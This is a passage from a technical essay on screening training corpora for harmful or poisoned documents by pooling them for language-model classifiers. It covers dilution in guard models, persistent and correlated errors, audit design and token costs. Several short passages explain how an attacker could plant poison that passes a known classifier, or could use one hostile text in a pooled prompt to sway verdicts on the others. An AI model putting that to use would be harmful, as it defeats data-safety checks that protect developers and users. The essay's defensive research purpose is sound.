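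Training such a classifier requires pools with known labels, but not a label for every document. Multiple-instance learning is an established technique for learning from labels on whole groups, or bags, of items. It usually processes each item separately before combining the results, so it reduces labelling work more than computation. For harmful topics, a developer could make training pools by mixing known harmful documents with clean ones. For poison, the developer would have to invent examples, and the classifier might learn to find only attacks that resemble them.

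## Finding one harmful text among many in a prompt

The simplest way to pool documents is to paste them one after another into a language model's prompt and ask whether any of them is harmful. This needs no new network and works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt, but the model still processes every word. The method depends on the second premise, that a check still comes out positive when only one document in the pool is positive.

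### How dilution changes the best pool size

Laboratories have measured dilution directly. Yang and Hong (2026), in *Bayesian group testing regression with a shape-free dilution curve*, cite a Covid-19 study in which estimated sensitivity was 93% in pools of 5, 91% in pools of 10 and 81% in pools of 50. They also cite a study of 10,141 blood donations, in which individual testing found hepatitis E in 17 donations and testing in pools of 96 found it in only eight.

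Four years after he published the splitting method, Hwang (1976) proposed a model of this fall in *Group Testing with a Dilution Effect*. Nambiar, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Quantitative Group Testing for Efficient and Accurate qPCR Screening of Pathogens*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Se}(g) = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)^{g^d}}$$

where d sets the strength of the dilution. At d = 0, a pool of any size has a sensitivity of 1. At d = 1, the sensitivity equals the chance that one randomly chosen member of a positive pool is positive, so testing the pool detects no more than testing one member at random. When positives are rare, the formula is close to g^(−d), and each doubling of the pool multiplies sensitivity by 2^(−d).

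*Pooled testing of traced contacts under superspreading dynamics* estimates d at 0.0455 from the same Covid-19 study. With that value, Hwang's formula gives 93%, 90% and 84% for the three pool sizes, close except for the largest. Nambiar and colleagues found that the formula fits real measurements poorly, so it is best treated as an illustration.

The table applies it to Dorfman's scheme at a prevalence of 0.1%, assuming no false positives and no errors in the second round.

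| Dilution (d) | Pool size with the fewest checks | Positives found | Checks per document | Best pool size that finds at least 90% | Checks per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 100% | 0.063 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 0.0455 | 36 | 85% | 0.058 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 69% | 0.052 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 27% | 0.033 | 1 | 1 |

A developer who looks only at the number of checks would respond to dilution by making the pools larger, because a missed pool needs no second round and so reduces the count. Haber, Malinovsky and Albert (2020) point this out in *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-Time in Disease Identification?* They recommend setting a minimum sensitivity first, then choosing the pool size that meets it with the fewest checks. The best pool size then shrinks quickly as dilution increases. In Hwang's model, the largest pool that keeps a sensitivity of s is about s^(−1/d), so even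 at d = 0.1, a developer who wants to find 90% of the positives can pool only two texts at a time.

Tatsuoka and colleagues note that dilution also depends on the number of positives in a pool, since several are easier to detect than one. That seldom helps when positives are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 98% of the 32-document pools with any positives have exactly one.

There is no particular reason to expect text to follow Hwang's curve. Unlike an antigen, which is diluted when blood samples are mixed, a harmful sentence stays the same however much text surrounds it. A model might detect it as easily among 20 documents as alone, but start to miss it among 200.

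### One harmful passage in a long text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) seems to be the closest test of the premise. It tested guard models, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe, on labelled samples from 17 safety benchmarks. Chen, Wu and Hu surrounded each sample with Wikipedia passages to reach a total length of between 256 and 32,768 words, after removing every passage that any guard in a filtering set had flagged. Each guard gave one answer for the whole input, as in a pooled check.

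They tested 13 models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting. Average sensitivity fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768 words, while average specificity fell by only 1.3 percentage points. The table shows five of the 15 results.

| Guard model | Sensitivity at 256 words | About 1,000 | About 4,000 | About 16,000 | About 32,000 | Specificity, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
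| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% | 81% to 80% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% | 67% to 78% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 63% | 33% | 85% to 95% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% | 92% to 98% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 84% to 57% |

If every document had 256 words, the columns would correspond roughly to pools of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 128. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard would then miss 19% of the positives in pools of 16, compared with 16% when checking documents singly, which is a small loss. LlamaGuard3 would miss 74% instead of 34%. Relative to its sensitivity on short inputs, LlamaGuard3's sensitivity falls about as much as Hwang's formula gives with d between 0.3 and 0.4, and at those values even pools of two miss too many positives. The sensitivity of PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard falls fairly slowly up to about 4,000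 words and then much faster, so a developer couldn't safely extrapolate from small pools to large ones.

The specificity figures look bad for pooling, because a guard that flags 20% of clean pools limits the saving from Dorfman's scheme to a factor of five. But the safe samples also came from safety benchmarks, which probably include harmless text that looks harmful, so specificity may be much higher on pools of ordinary web pages. Chen and colleagues also counted unreadable answers as wrong, although these don't show that a guard misjudged the text. WildGuard gave such answers 40% of the time at the longest length.

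Adding filler lengthens the input and makes the harmful passage a smaller share of it. To separate the two effects, Chen, Wu and Hu ran a second test that filled the input with copies of the harmful passage instead. Sensitivity fell from 85% to 68% with copies and from 76% to 25% with filler. So most of the loss with filler comes from dilution, and a model that handles longer inputs well wouldn't necessarily avoid it.

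Sensitivity also fell steadily as the passage's share of the words shrank. For passages in the role of a user's prompt, it was 74% when they made up at least half of the input and 32% when they made up less than 0.5%. In a document that is only partly harmful, the harmful text is diluted even before pooling. A 100-word passage is 10% of a 1,000-word document and 0.3% of a pool of 32 such documents.

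Chen, Wu and Hu traced the failure to attention, which is how a language model weights the parts of its input. The weights add up to one, so more filler can leave less for the harmful passage. In the six guards they examined, the passage's share of the attention fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest inputs. As it fell, the guards became less likely to answer "unsafe". When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, sensitivity rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead kept an equal amount of random filler, sensitivity fell to 24%.

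The more effective remedy was to cut the input into chunks and check each one, which raised the six guards' average score on five benchmarks by 22%. For a developer who wants to pool documents, this amounts to using smaller pools. The other remedy leaves the input whole and strengthens the few attention components that focus on harmful passages. It raised the average by 13% but requires access to the model's internals.

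A different type of guard has a similar problem with long prompts. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied a guard that compares a model's internal state at the end of the input with its state on 100 labelled examples. Averaged over two models with about 4 billion parameters, the chance that the guard scored a random harmful input higher than a random harmless one fell from 0.74 on inputs of up to 256 tokens to 0.55 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, where guessing would give 0.5.

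Dilution can explain only part of that fall, because the harmful topic ran throughout the long inputs. Another cause was that all the labelled examples were short. Using longer examples for long inputs raised the score to 0.72, and reading the model's state at every 256th token as well raised it to 0.83. The second change takes only one pass through the text, so a developer could perhaps read the state at the end of each document in a pool and score each one separately, without a second round. Nobody seems to have tried this with unrelated documents.

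### Listing the harmful sentences

Ghorbanpour and Fraser set a harder task in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave models a numbered list of unrelated sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The models were Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the sentences came from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. Prompts ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and harmful sentences made up 5% to 50% of each prompt. Ghorbanpour and Fraser repeated every setting 128 times, with a fresh random draw each time, and extended some tests of Qwen and Mistral to 30,000 tokens.

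They first tested the models on one sentence at a time. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then precision, which is the share of flagged sentences that were harmful.

| Collection | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89%, 48% | 71%, 59% | 90%, 49% |
| Offensive language | 89%, 43% | 77%, 55% | 84%, 48% |
| Toxic comments | 98%, 28% | 94%, 47% | 97%, 29% |

The models found most of the harmful sentences but raised many false alarms. The figures for toxic comments imply that Llama 3 flagged about 30% of the harmless comments. If it flagged harmless sentences independently at that rate, it would flag at least one sentence in 97% of clean ten-sentence pools.

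In long prompts, the models flagged sentences less readily. They flagged about as many sentences as were actually harmful, but often the wrong ones. Llama 3's sensitivity was lower than on single sentences in all three collections, and it fell further as prompts got longer. Its precision was sometimes better, at least in prompts of up to 1,500 tokens. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total, both sensitivity and precision fell. The other two models showed the same pattern.

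The models generally did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third of the prompt and worst when they were in the last third, although Mistral sometimes did slightly better in the middle. A developer who checks a pool twice could reverse the order of the documents the second time.

The models found explicit harm more easily than implicit harm, such as an insult that the writer only hints at. On single sentences from the offensive-language collection, Qwen found 87% of the explicit cases and 59% of the implicit ones, while Llama 3 found 94% and 81%. The gap remained in prompts of 1,500 tokens. Poisoned documents are likely to be disguised, so the results on implicit cases are probably the better guide to how well a model would find them.

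These results are hard to translate into the sensitivity of a pooled check. Detecting one harmful sentence is enough to flag a pool, so a model that finds only two of ten still classifies the pool correctly. Most of the prompts had several harmful sentences. The closest case to a pool with one positive is the shortest prompt with the smallest harmful share, which has about one harmful sentence in 20. For a given length, sensitivity was lowest at that share.

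### Labelling every text in a batch

Results from experiments with batch prompting are more favourable. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs by classifying one text at a time*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets per prompt. The four tasks included deciding whether a tweet was relevant and which topic it was about. For six of the eight models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within two percentage points of accuracy with one.

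Performance fell more with larger batches. The Google and Alibaba models lost three or four points when batches reached 1,000 tweets. Two small OpenAI reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches and often failed to return a usable list. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points. Performance fell more than average on the relevance task, which is closest to screening because it has a yes-or-no answer. Most models lost five to nine points on it with batches of 1,000 tweets.

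Batching sometimes improves accuracy. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* by Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the titles of congressional bills into topics. With more than half of the prompt designs, some larger batch was more accurate than one title at a time. Performance dropped noticeably at 1,000 titles per prompt, especially for GPT-4o. Pipal and colleagues also found that batching helped when their models sorted tweets by topic, and suggest that the other tweets help a model distinguish between categories.

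Other models lose accuracy at much smaller batch sizes. Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, tested three Qwen3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on batches of up to 64 items. Accuracy was stable below about 16 items when the models sorted news stories by topic, and below about eight when they solved school mathematics problems. It fell sharply in larger batches, most of all for the smallest model.

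### Why the findings differ

Model strength explains some of the difference. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's study used small models from 2024, while Pipal and colleagues used commercial models from 2025 and 2026. Size alone is a poor predictor of performance, though. In *LongGuard*, the 20-billion-parameter guard held up best, but the 12-billion-parameter LlamaGuard4 fell from 56% to 7%, worse than several smaller guards.

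Commercial models also differ in how well they retrieve facts from different depths of a long text, according to *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found literally stated facts almost perfectly at every depth, while GPT-5-mini dropped to about 80% for facts exactly halfway through. When the answer required inference, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to nearly 50% in the middle of the text. Screening is probably harder than retrieving a stated fact, because the question doesn't specify which words to look for.

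Some of the disagreement disappears when the prompts are compared by length. If a tweet takes about 50 tokens, 100 tweets come to 5,000 tokens, which is close to the 4,000 words at which the better guards still worked well. The same prompt would hold only five documents of 1,000 tokens, which would limit the saving to a factor of five. Batch sizes that work for tweets therefore shouldn't be used as pool sizes for web pages.

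The form of the answer may also matter. In batch prompting, the model labels each text in turn and can concentrate on that text as it writes the label. A single yes or no has to draw on the whole pool at once. If this explains part of the difference, it might work better to ask the model to list the numbers of any harmful documents than to ask whether there are any. When harmful documents are rare, the list would nearly always be empty, so writing it would take almost no extra compute.

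Most of the batching experiments measured accuracy, which can also understate a loss of sensitivity. In the relevance task, 59% of the tweets were relevant. If the entire five-to-nine-point drop in accuracy came from missed relevant tweets, sensitivity fell by about 8 to 15 points. It could have fallen further if the models also raised fewer false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, accuracy would be nearly useless, since a model that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate.

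The prevalence of harmful text may also affect how much models flag. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that models adjust the number of sentences they flag to the apparent share of harmful ones. A model that has read 99 harmless documents might therefore need stronger evidence to flag the hundredth. The batching experiments can't show whether this happens, because none put one positive among many negatives. *LongGuard* did, but it used filler from an encyclopedia rather than separate documents. None of these studies measures how well the strongest current models find one harmful document in a pool of ordinary ones.

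### A measurement that would settle the premise

Measurements of one classifier's sensitivity and specificity at each pool size are missing. To measure sensitivity, an experimenter would put a known positive document among clean documents from the same corpus, in pools of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Using the same positives at every size would make the comparison fairer. The experimenter should also vary the positive's position in the pool and report results separately for explicit and disguised positives.

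Putting one positive in each pool is realistic for rare documents if each pool goes into a fresh prompt, because the model's output then depends only on that prompt and not on how many other pools are positive. The experiment therefore doesn't need a corpus in which positives are as rare as in real life. About 400 positives would be enough to measure a sensitivity near 90% to within three percentage points at each pool size.

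Measuring specificity takes more pools, because small differences in it have large effects. Seeing no false alarms in 3,000 clean pools would give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, though, 3,000 random pools of 32 would contain about 96 harmful documents, so someone would have to read the flagged pools to identify the false alarms.

Ordinary screening results can't replace this experiment. Yang and Hong prove that pooled results alone are not enough to distinguish a higher prevalence from a lower pooled sensitivity.

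Haber and colleagues estimated how large such a validation study would have to be in medicine. At a prevalence of 5%, with sensitivity falling by two percentage points for each person added to a pool, the study would need about 32,000 people and 93,000 tests. Pooling would then save tests overall only in a population of more than about 147,000. Most of that effort goes into finding enough positives by chance, but a developer can insert known positives instead. On a corpus of a billion documents, pooling would save many times more tests than even the medical version of the study would use.

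With the two curves in hand, the developer can calculate the expected number of checks per document in Dorfman's scheme from the formula that Haber and colleagues give:

$$\frac{1}{g} + \mathrm{Se}(g) - \big(\mathrm{Se}(g)+\mathrm{Sp}(g)-1\big)(1-p)^g$$

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 80% on prompts of about 4,000 words. If these figures held for pools of 16 documents at a prevalence of 0.1%, pooled screening would take 0.27 checks per document. If specificity on ordinary documents were 99% instead, it would take 0.085.

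## When the classifier makes the same mistake again

The repairs for unreliable checks treat each new result as new evidence. That works if the classifier's errors are independent, so that missing a positive document once makes it no more likely to miss that document the next time. If an error is persistent, the classifier repeats it whenever it checks the same thing.

Group-testing theory mostly assumes that errors are independent from one test to the next. The noise model in *Group Testing with General Correlation Using Hypergraphs* (2024) flips each result with a fixed probability, independently of the other tests. According to *Group testing with Random Pools* (2007), error rates in such models are usually constant or depend only on pool size. Aldridge and colleagues describe a dilution model in which a positive item can fail to register in a test, but these failures are also independent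 across tests.

Sorting theorists have studied persistent errors. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, assume that comparing the same two items always gives the same answer, right or wrong. No algorithm can then reliably produce a perfect order. An algorithm can still get close, because errors on different pairs are independent, so comparisons with other items partly make up for a wrong one.

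Regrouping documents works in a similar way if the error depends on the pool. A classifier that misses a document in one pool may find it in another, and the *LongGuard* tests showed that the surrounding text affects detection. But if the classifier misses a document because of the document's own content, it will miss that document in every pool. This seems to happen with blood and swab tests too. *Performance of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests* reports on more than 1,600 Covid-19 samples tested in pools of four and eight on three systems. All the false negatives came from pools that contained samples with little virus.

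### The limit on recall

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9. If its errors are independent, three checks will all miss the same positive only once in 1,000 times. Now suppose instead that it detects the same 90% of positives every time. Its sensitivity on a single check is still 0.9, but it misses the other 10% however many times it checks them. Recall, the share of all positives that the whole screen finds, therefore can't rise above 90%.

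More generally, if a share b of positives is undetectable and each check detects the others with probability s, the chance that m independent checks all miss a positive is

$$b + (1-b)(1-s)^m$$

Extra checks shrink only the second term.

Real classifiers probably fall between the two extremes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) model each item as having its own probability of error. The correlation ρ measures how similar repeated results on the same item are. The table uses their model to show the chance that every check misses a positive when the classifier's average sensitivity is 0.9.

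| Correlation (ρ) | 1 check | 2 checks | 3 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9.1% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| 1 (fully persistent) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

### How often errors come back

Zhang and Martinez also measured this correlation. They had seven language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. The models kept their usual randomness, so the verdicts could vary. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93. N runs with correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent runs, so ten runs were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81. Even an unlimited number would have been equivalent to less than two. Screening for harm is a different task, so the correlation there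 could be higher or lower.

Repeating a classification adds even less when the randomness is turned down. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), three models each sorted German survey answers into categories twice. One gave identical results, and the others scored 0.95 and 0.99 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect.

There is some evidence that repeating a check can change the result. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning a language-model judge with nothing changed altered 21.2% of its individual outcomes. That judge compared pairs of answers, and many of the comparisons were probably close. Repeating a check may therefore help with borderline documents, but not much with those that the classifier confidently misclassifies.

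Rewording a document changes the input more than rerunning the check does. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) gave six guard models several paraphrases of the same texts. When a guard had confidently labelled the original unsafe, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. When it had confidently labelled the original safe, this happened in less than 1% of cases. The confidently unsafe group may have been small, but the difference is large, and it favours an attacker, who can try several wordings and plant one that passes. A developer who paraphrased documents that had already passed would rarely get a different verdict, although most of those documents are presumably harmless.

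### False certainty

Persistent errors also make the Bayesian posterior overconfident if the update assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the prevalence is 1%, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.99, and a document tests negative three times. Assuming independent errors, the chance that it is actually positive is about one in 96,000. If the classifier instead treats 10% of positives exactly like clean documents and always detects the rest, the correct figure is about one in 1,000. In a corpus of a million documents, the tester would expect about 10 missed positives when there would be about 1,000. Each further negative result widens the gap because it lowers the calculated probability but does not change the real one.

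Zhang and Martinez saw this when they fitted a Bayesian model that assumed independence to real verdicts from 42 combinations of language model judge, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for how often the judge accepted a wrong answer never contained the true rate, and it underestimated the total error every time. A judge with persistent errors gives nearly unanimous verdicts on most items, and under the independence assumption, unanimity counts as evidence of accuracy.

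False positives can also persist. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, mention that an infection with a different parasite can trigger false positives on several medical tests. A harmless article about malware might similarly trigger repeated false positives from a text classifier. That makes repeated positive results weak evidence of poison. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and one clean document in 10,000 always tests positive. About 100,000 clean documents would then test positive every time, so even after many positive results, the chance that a document is poisoned would be only about 0.25%.

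The developer can correct the posterior by including the undetectable share, b, in the model. In the example, the probability that a document is positive then never falls below about 0.1%, however many negative results it gets. The mutual information of another check on that document approaches zero, so the tester stops wasting checks. This corrects the overconfidence but finds no more positives, and the developer still has to estimate b.

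### When persistence helps

Assuming independence can also make pooling look worse than it is. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and independent errors, Dorfman's scheme finds only 81% of positives, because the classifier has to detect each one twice. If misses are fully persistent, a classifier that detects a positive once will detect it again, so the scheme finds 90%.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2020) proved in *Group Testing Enables Asymptomatic Screening for COVID-19 Mitigation* that when a test's misses depend on the amount of virus in a sample, Dorfman's scheme loses fewer positives than it would with independent errors. They proved the same for a scheme that arranges samples in a square and pools each row and column.

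Splitting benefits more from persistent misses because it needs more detections to find a document. In the earlier example of Hwang's method, finding document 77 took six positive results. If the classifier misses 10% of positives and makes no other errors, the chance of getting all six is 53% if the misses are independent and 90% if they are fully persistent.

Lin and colleagues add that a laboratory can confirm positive results with an extra test and lose few real cases. The extra test removes false positives because most come from contamination, which is unlikely to happen twice. An extra check on text would also lose few true positives, but it wouldn't remove a false alarm caused by the document itself.

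### Why a classifier misses the same documents

Keddie and colleagues give two general reasons why medical tests make the same errors: some cases are harder to detect than others, and tests often rely on the same mechanism. Both reasons seem likely to apply to text.

Documents unlike the classifier's training data can be difficult to classify. Pinneri and Louizos rewrote texts in styles such as legal language and pirate talk. Among texts that a guard had confidently called safe, the share whose label was reversed at least once rose from under 1% to 6% for Llama Guard and 19% for Granite Guardian. Training on paraphrases made the guards more consistent overall, but some versions of the training did this partly by making the guards tend to call everything safe. Implicit wording also makes classification harder, as the lower detection rates for hinted insults showed.

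Poison is likely to be worse than either. An attacker with access to the classifier, or a similar one, can test each document and plant only those that pass. The classifier's sensitivity to the planted documents could then be close to zero, even if its average on known examples is 0.9. Pooling adds another risk, since Yue and Yao (2025) found in *Efficient but Vulnerable* that one hostile text can alter a model's answers about other texts in the same prompt.

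### Adding a different classifier

A second classifier may miss the same documents as the first, because strong models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

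Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The errors of a leading model and a smaller, freely downloadable one had a correlation of only 0.07.

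Judging by these figures, a weaker classifier could be the more useful addition. Suppose the first classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9, and the developer flags any document that either classifier flags. A second classifier with the same sensitivity would leave 1% of positives undetected if the two classifiers' errors were independent, but 6% if their correlation were 0.56. A second classifier with a sensitivity of only 0.7 would leave 4% undetected if the correlation were 0.07. However, the weaker classifier might raise more false alarms, and the correlations could be different for screening.

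New prompts seem to add less than new models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt, which together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. However, Hossain and colleagues found no advantage for new families on one of their datasets. Even a different type of model may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judge called a decision model.

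How the developer combines the results also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Flagging a document when any classifier flags it could recover some positives that a majority would miss, but it would also produce more false positives. If 15 classifiers each had a specificity of 0.99 and made independent false alarms, this rule would flag 14% of clean documents.

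### Measuring what the classifier misses

Comparing classifiers can't reveal a positive that all of them miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a way to find some shared errors without labels, by looking for contradictions in the models' answers, but consistent errors don't produce contradictions. Medical researchers have a similar problem. *Latent Class Analysis*, on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, explains that with ten or fewer tests it is hard to tell from the results how the tests' errors depend on each other. Different assumptions about this can give substantially different estimates of sensitivity. One solution is to establish the true status of some cases by other means.

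For harmful topics, people can read a random sample of the documents that the classifier cleared. In the example with a prevalence of 1%, reading 3,000 documents that had each tested negative three times would give a 95% chance of finding at least one positive if the classifier could never detect a tenth of positives. If errors were independent, the chance would be about 3%. Finding even one positive would therefore be strong evidence of persistent errors.

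Random audits don't work for finding poisoned documents, which are too rare to turn up in a sample small enough for people to read. People might also fail to recognise them. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked people to pick out clean images from a poisoned collection. When the attack altered the images slightly and left their labels correct, people did little better than chance.

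The developer can instead test for persistent errors with planted positives, as when measuring sensitivity, by putting each one through several different pools. Suppose 400 examples each go through three pools and the sensitivity is 0.9. If errors are independent, the classifier would probably miss at most one example in all three pools. If errors are fully persistent, it would miss about 40 in all three, and reading those would show which kinds of document cause trouble. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes.

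Planted examples measure how much the classifier misses, but they can't be used to find the real documents it missed. Zhang and Martinez found a similar limit when they revealed the true labels of 10% of their items. Where the judge was better than chance, this reduced the average error in the estimated prevalence from 12 percentage points to 3, but it didn't improve the ranking of the remaining items.

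The estimate also covers only the kinds of document that the developer thought to plant. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the same difficulty in searches at sea. After a failed search, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of each searched location according to how likely the sensors were to detect the wreck if it was there. Analysts often have to guess that likelihood because nobody has tested the sensors on the object they are looking for.

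A developer looking for unknown poison also has to guess, but can guess more cautiously. A team that hasn't seen the classifier's training data could write disguised examples and try to get them past the classifier. The developer could then plan around the sensitivity for the hardest kind of example rather than the average. If the classifier repeatedly missed 40% of that kind, the developer should set b to 0.4 when calculating how much poison of that kind might remain.

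## What a check costs and what it returns

Most of the savings calculated so far are in the number of checks. They save money or time only if checking a pool costs about as much as checking a single document, which is the fourth premise. Aldridge and colleagues measure a scheme by its rate, the number of bits of information it yields per test, and count every test equally however many items it includes. That suits blood samples better than documents, because a language model has to read everything in the pool.

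### Four units of cost

A developer can count the cost of screening in at least four units:

- checks, or calls to the classifier
- tokens that the classifier reads and writes
- computation, the arithmetic needed to process those tokens
- the time people spend reading what the classifier flags

Pooling mainly reduces the number of checks, which helps if a provider limits requests per minute or each request has a long fixed delay. But providers mostly charge by the token, and developers who run their own models pay for the computation.

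Each check begins with instructions that describe what to look for. Suppose these take F tokens and each document takes L. Checking one document takes F + L tokens, and checking a pool of g documents takes F + gL, or F/g + L per document. Pooling spreads the instructions over more documents but leaves L unchanged, so the saving has a limit:

$$\frac{F+L}{F/g+L} < 1 + \frac{F}{L}$$

The table shows the number of tokens per document for a 30-token post and a 1,000-token web page when the instructions take 500 tokens.

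| Pool size | Short post | Saving | Web page | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | none | 1,500 | none |
| 2 | 280 | 1.9 times | 1,250 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 80 | 6.6 times | 1,050 | 1.43 times |
| 32 | 46 | 11.6 times | 1,016 | 1.48 times |
| 100 | 35 | 15.1 times | 1,005 | 1.49 times |
| No limit | 30 | 17.7 times | 1,000 | 1.5 times |

For web pages, even an unlimited pool saves only a third of the tokens, and pools of 10 already get 90% of that saving. Since larger pools risk more dilution, there is little reason to go much beyond 10.

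These figures exclude the second round. At a prevalence of 0.1%, Dorfman's scheme with pools of 32 takes 94% fewer checks than individual screening. With the second round included, it uses 88% fewer tokens for short posts but only 29% fewer for web pages.

False alarms can use up most of the remaining savings, because the classifier must reread every document in a falsely flagged pool. With GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's specificity of about 80%, pools of 16 took 27% as many checks as individual screening, but for web pages they would take 90% as many tokens.

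Halving also has less of an advantage when measured in tokens instead of checks. To find one positive in a pool of 32, halving takes 5 further checks and Dorfman's scheme takes 32, or 6.4 times as many. But the 5 checks cover 31 documents in total. For web pages, halving takes 33,500 tokens and Dorfman's scheme takes 48,000, only 1.4 times as many.

### Longer prompts take more computation per token

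Counting tokens still makes pooling look more efficient than it is, because a token in a long prompt takes more computation than a token in a short one. In a standard language model, some of the work is the same for every token, but attention compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the total computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

In a rough calculation for a model built like the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (32 layers and a width of 4,096), attention adds about 2% to the computation for a single web page with instructions. For a pool of 32 web pages it adds about 53%, which cancels the entire saving on instructions. Pools of eight pages still save about 21%. Short posts are hardly affected, since 32 of them with instructions come to only 1,460 tokens. Models that restrict attention to nearby tokens would lose less of the saving, but they might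 be worse at picking out one document.

The price per token can also jump when a prompt is longer. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for high-volume tasks such as classification, costs $0.10 per million input tokens in prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 in longer ones. A pool of 100 web pages with instructions has 100,500 tokens, so checking it would cost more than three times as much as checking the pages individually.

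### Storing the instructions

Prompt caching gets most of the same saving without pooling. When many prompts start with the same text, the provider can process that text once, store the result, and reuse it. Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual input price for stored tokens on Haiku 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. The stored text must have at least 512 tokens on these models, so the developer would have to add 12 tokens to the 500-token instructions.

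Stored tokens cost a tenth of the ordinary price, so 512 of them cost about as much as 51 ordinary ones. Pooling can then cut the cost by a factor of at most 2.7 for short posts, down from 17.7, and at most 1.05 for web pages, down from 1.5. The next table applies Haiku 5.5 prices to a billion web pages at a prevalence of 0.1%, assuming no errors and ignoring the cost of output.

| Method | Cost of input |
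|---|---|
| One by one | $150,000 |
| Dorfman's scheme, pools of 32 | $106,000 |
| One by one, stored instructions | $105,000 |
| Dorfman's scheme, pools of 32, stored instructions | $103,500 |

Caching saves slightly more than pooling does, and it has no risk of dilution because the classifier still sees one document at a time. Adding pooling to caching saves less than 2%.

OpenAI requires at least 1,024 tokens on its recent models, which would seem to rule out short instructions. But it also gives a formula for when padding them pays. With M as the minimum length, r and w as the prices of reading and writing stored tokens relative to ordinary ones, and N as the number of requests, padding is cheaper if the instructions are longer than

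$$M\left(r + \frac{w-r}{N}\right)$$

For a very large number of requests at the usual price of r = 0.1, this is about 102 tokens. A developer with 500 tokens of instructions should therefore add 524 tokens of examples, which might also make the classifier more accurate.

Asking several questions about each document at once also saves tokens, and unlike pooling, it reduces the number of times the classifier reads the document. If a developer is looking for five kinds of harm, each with 500 tokens of instructions, checking a 1,000-token web page takes 7,500 tokens with separate prompts and 3,500 with a combined one. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* tested combined prompts on batches of 25 tweets. With up to 10 questions per prompt, accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of asking one question at a time for seven of the eight models.

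### What batching has saved in practice

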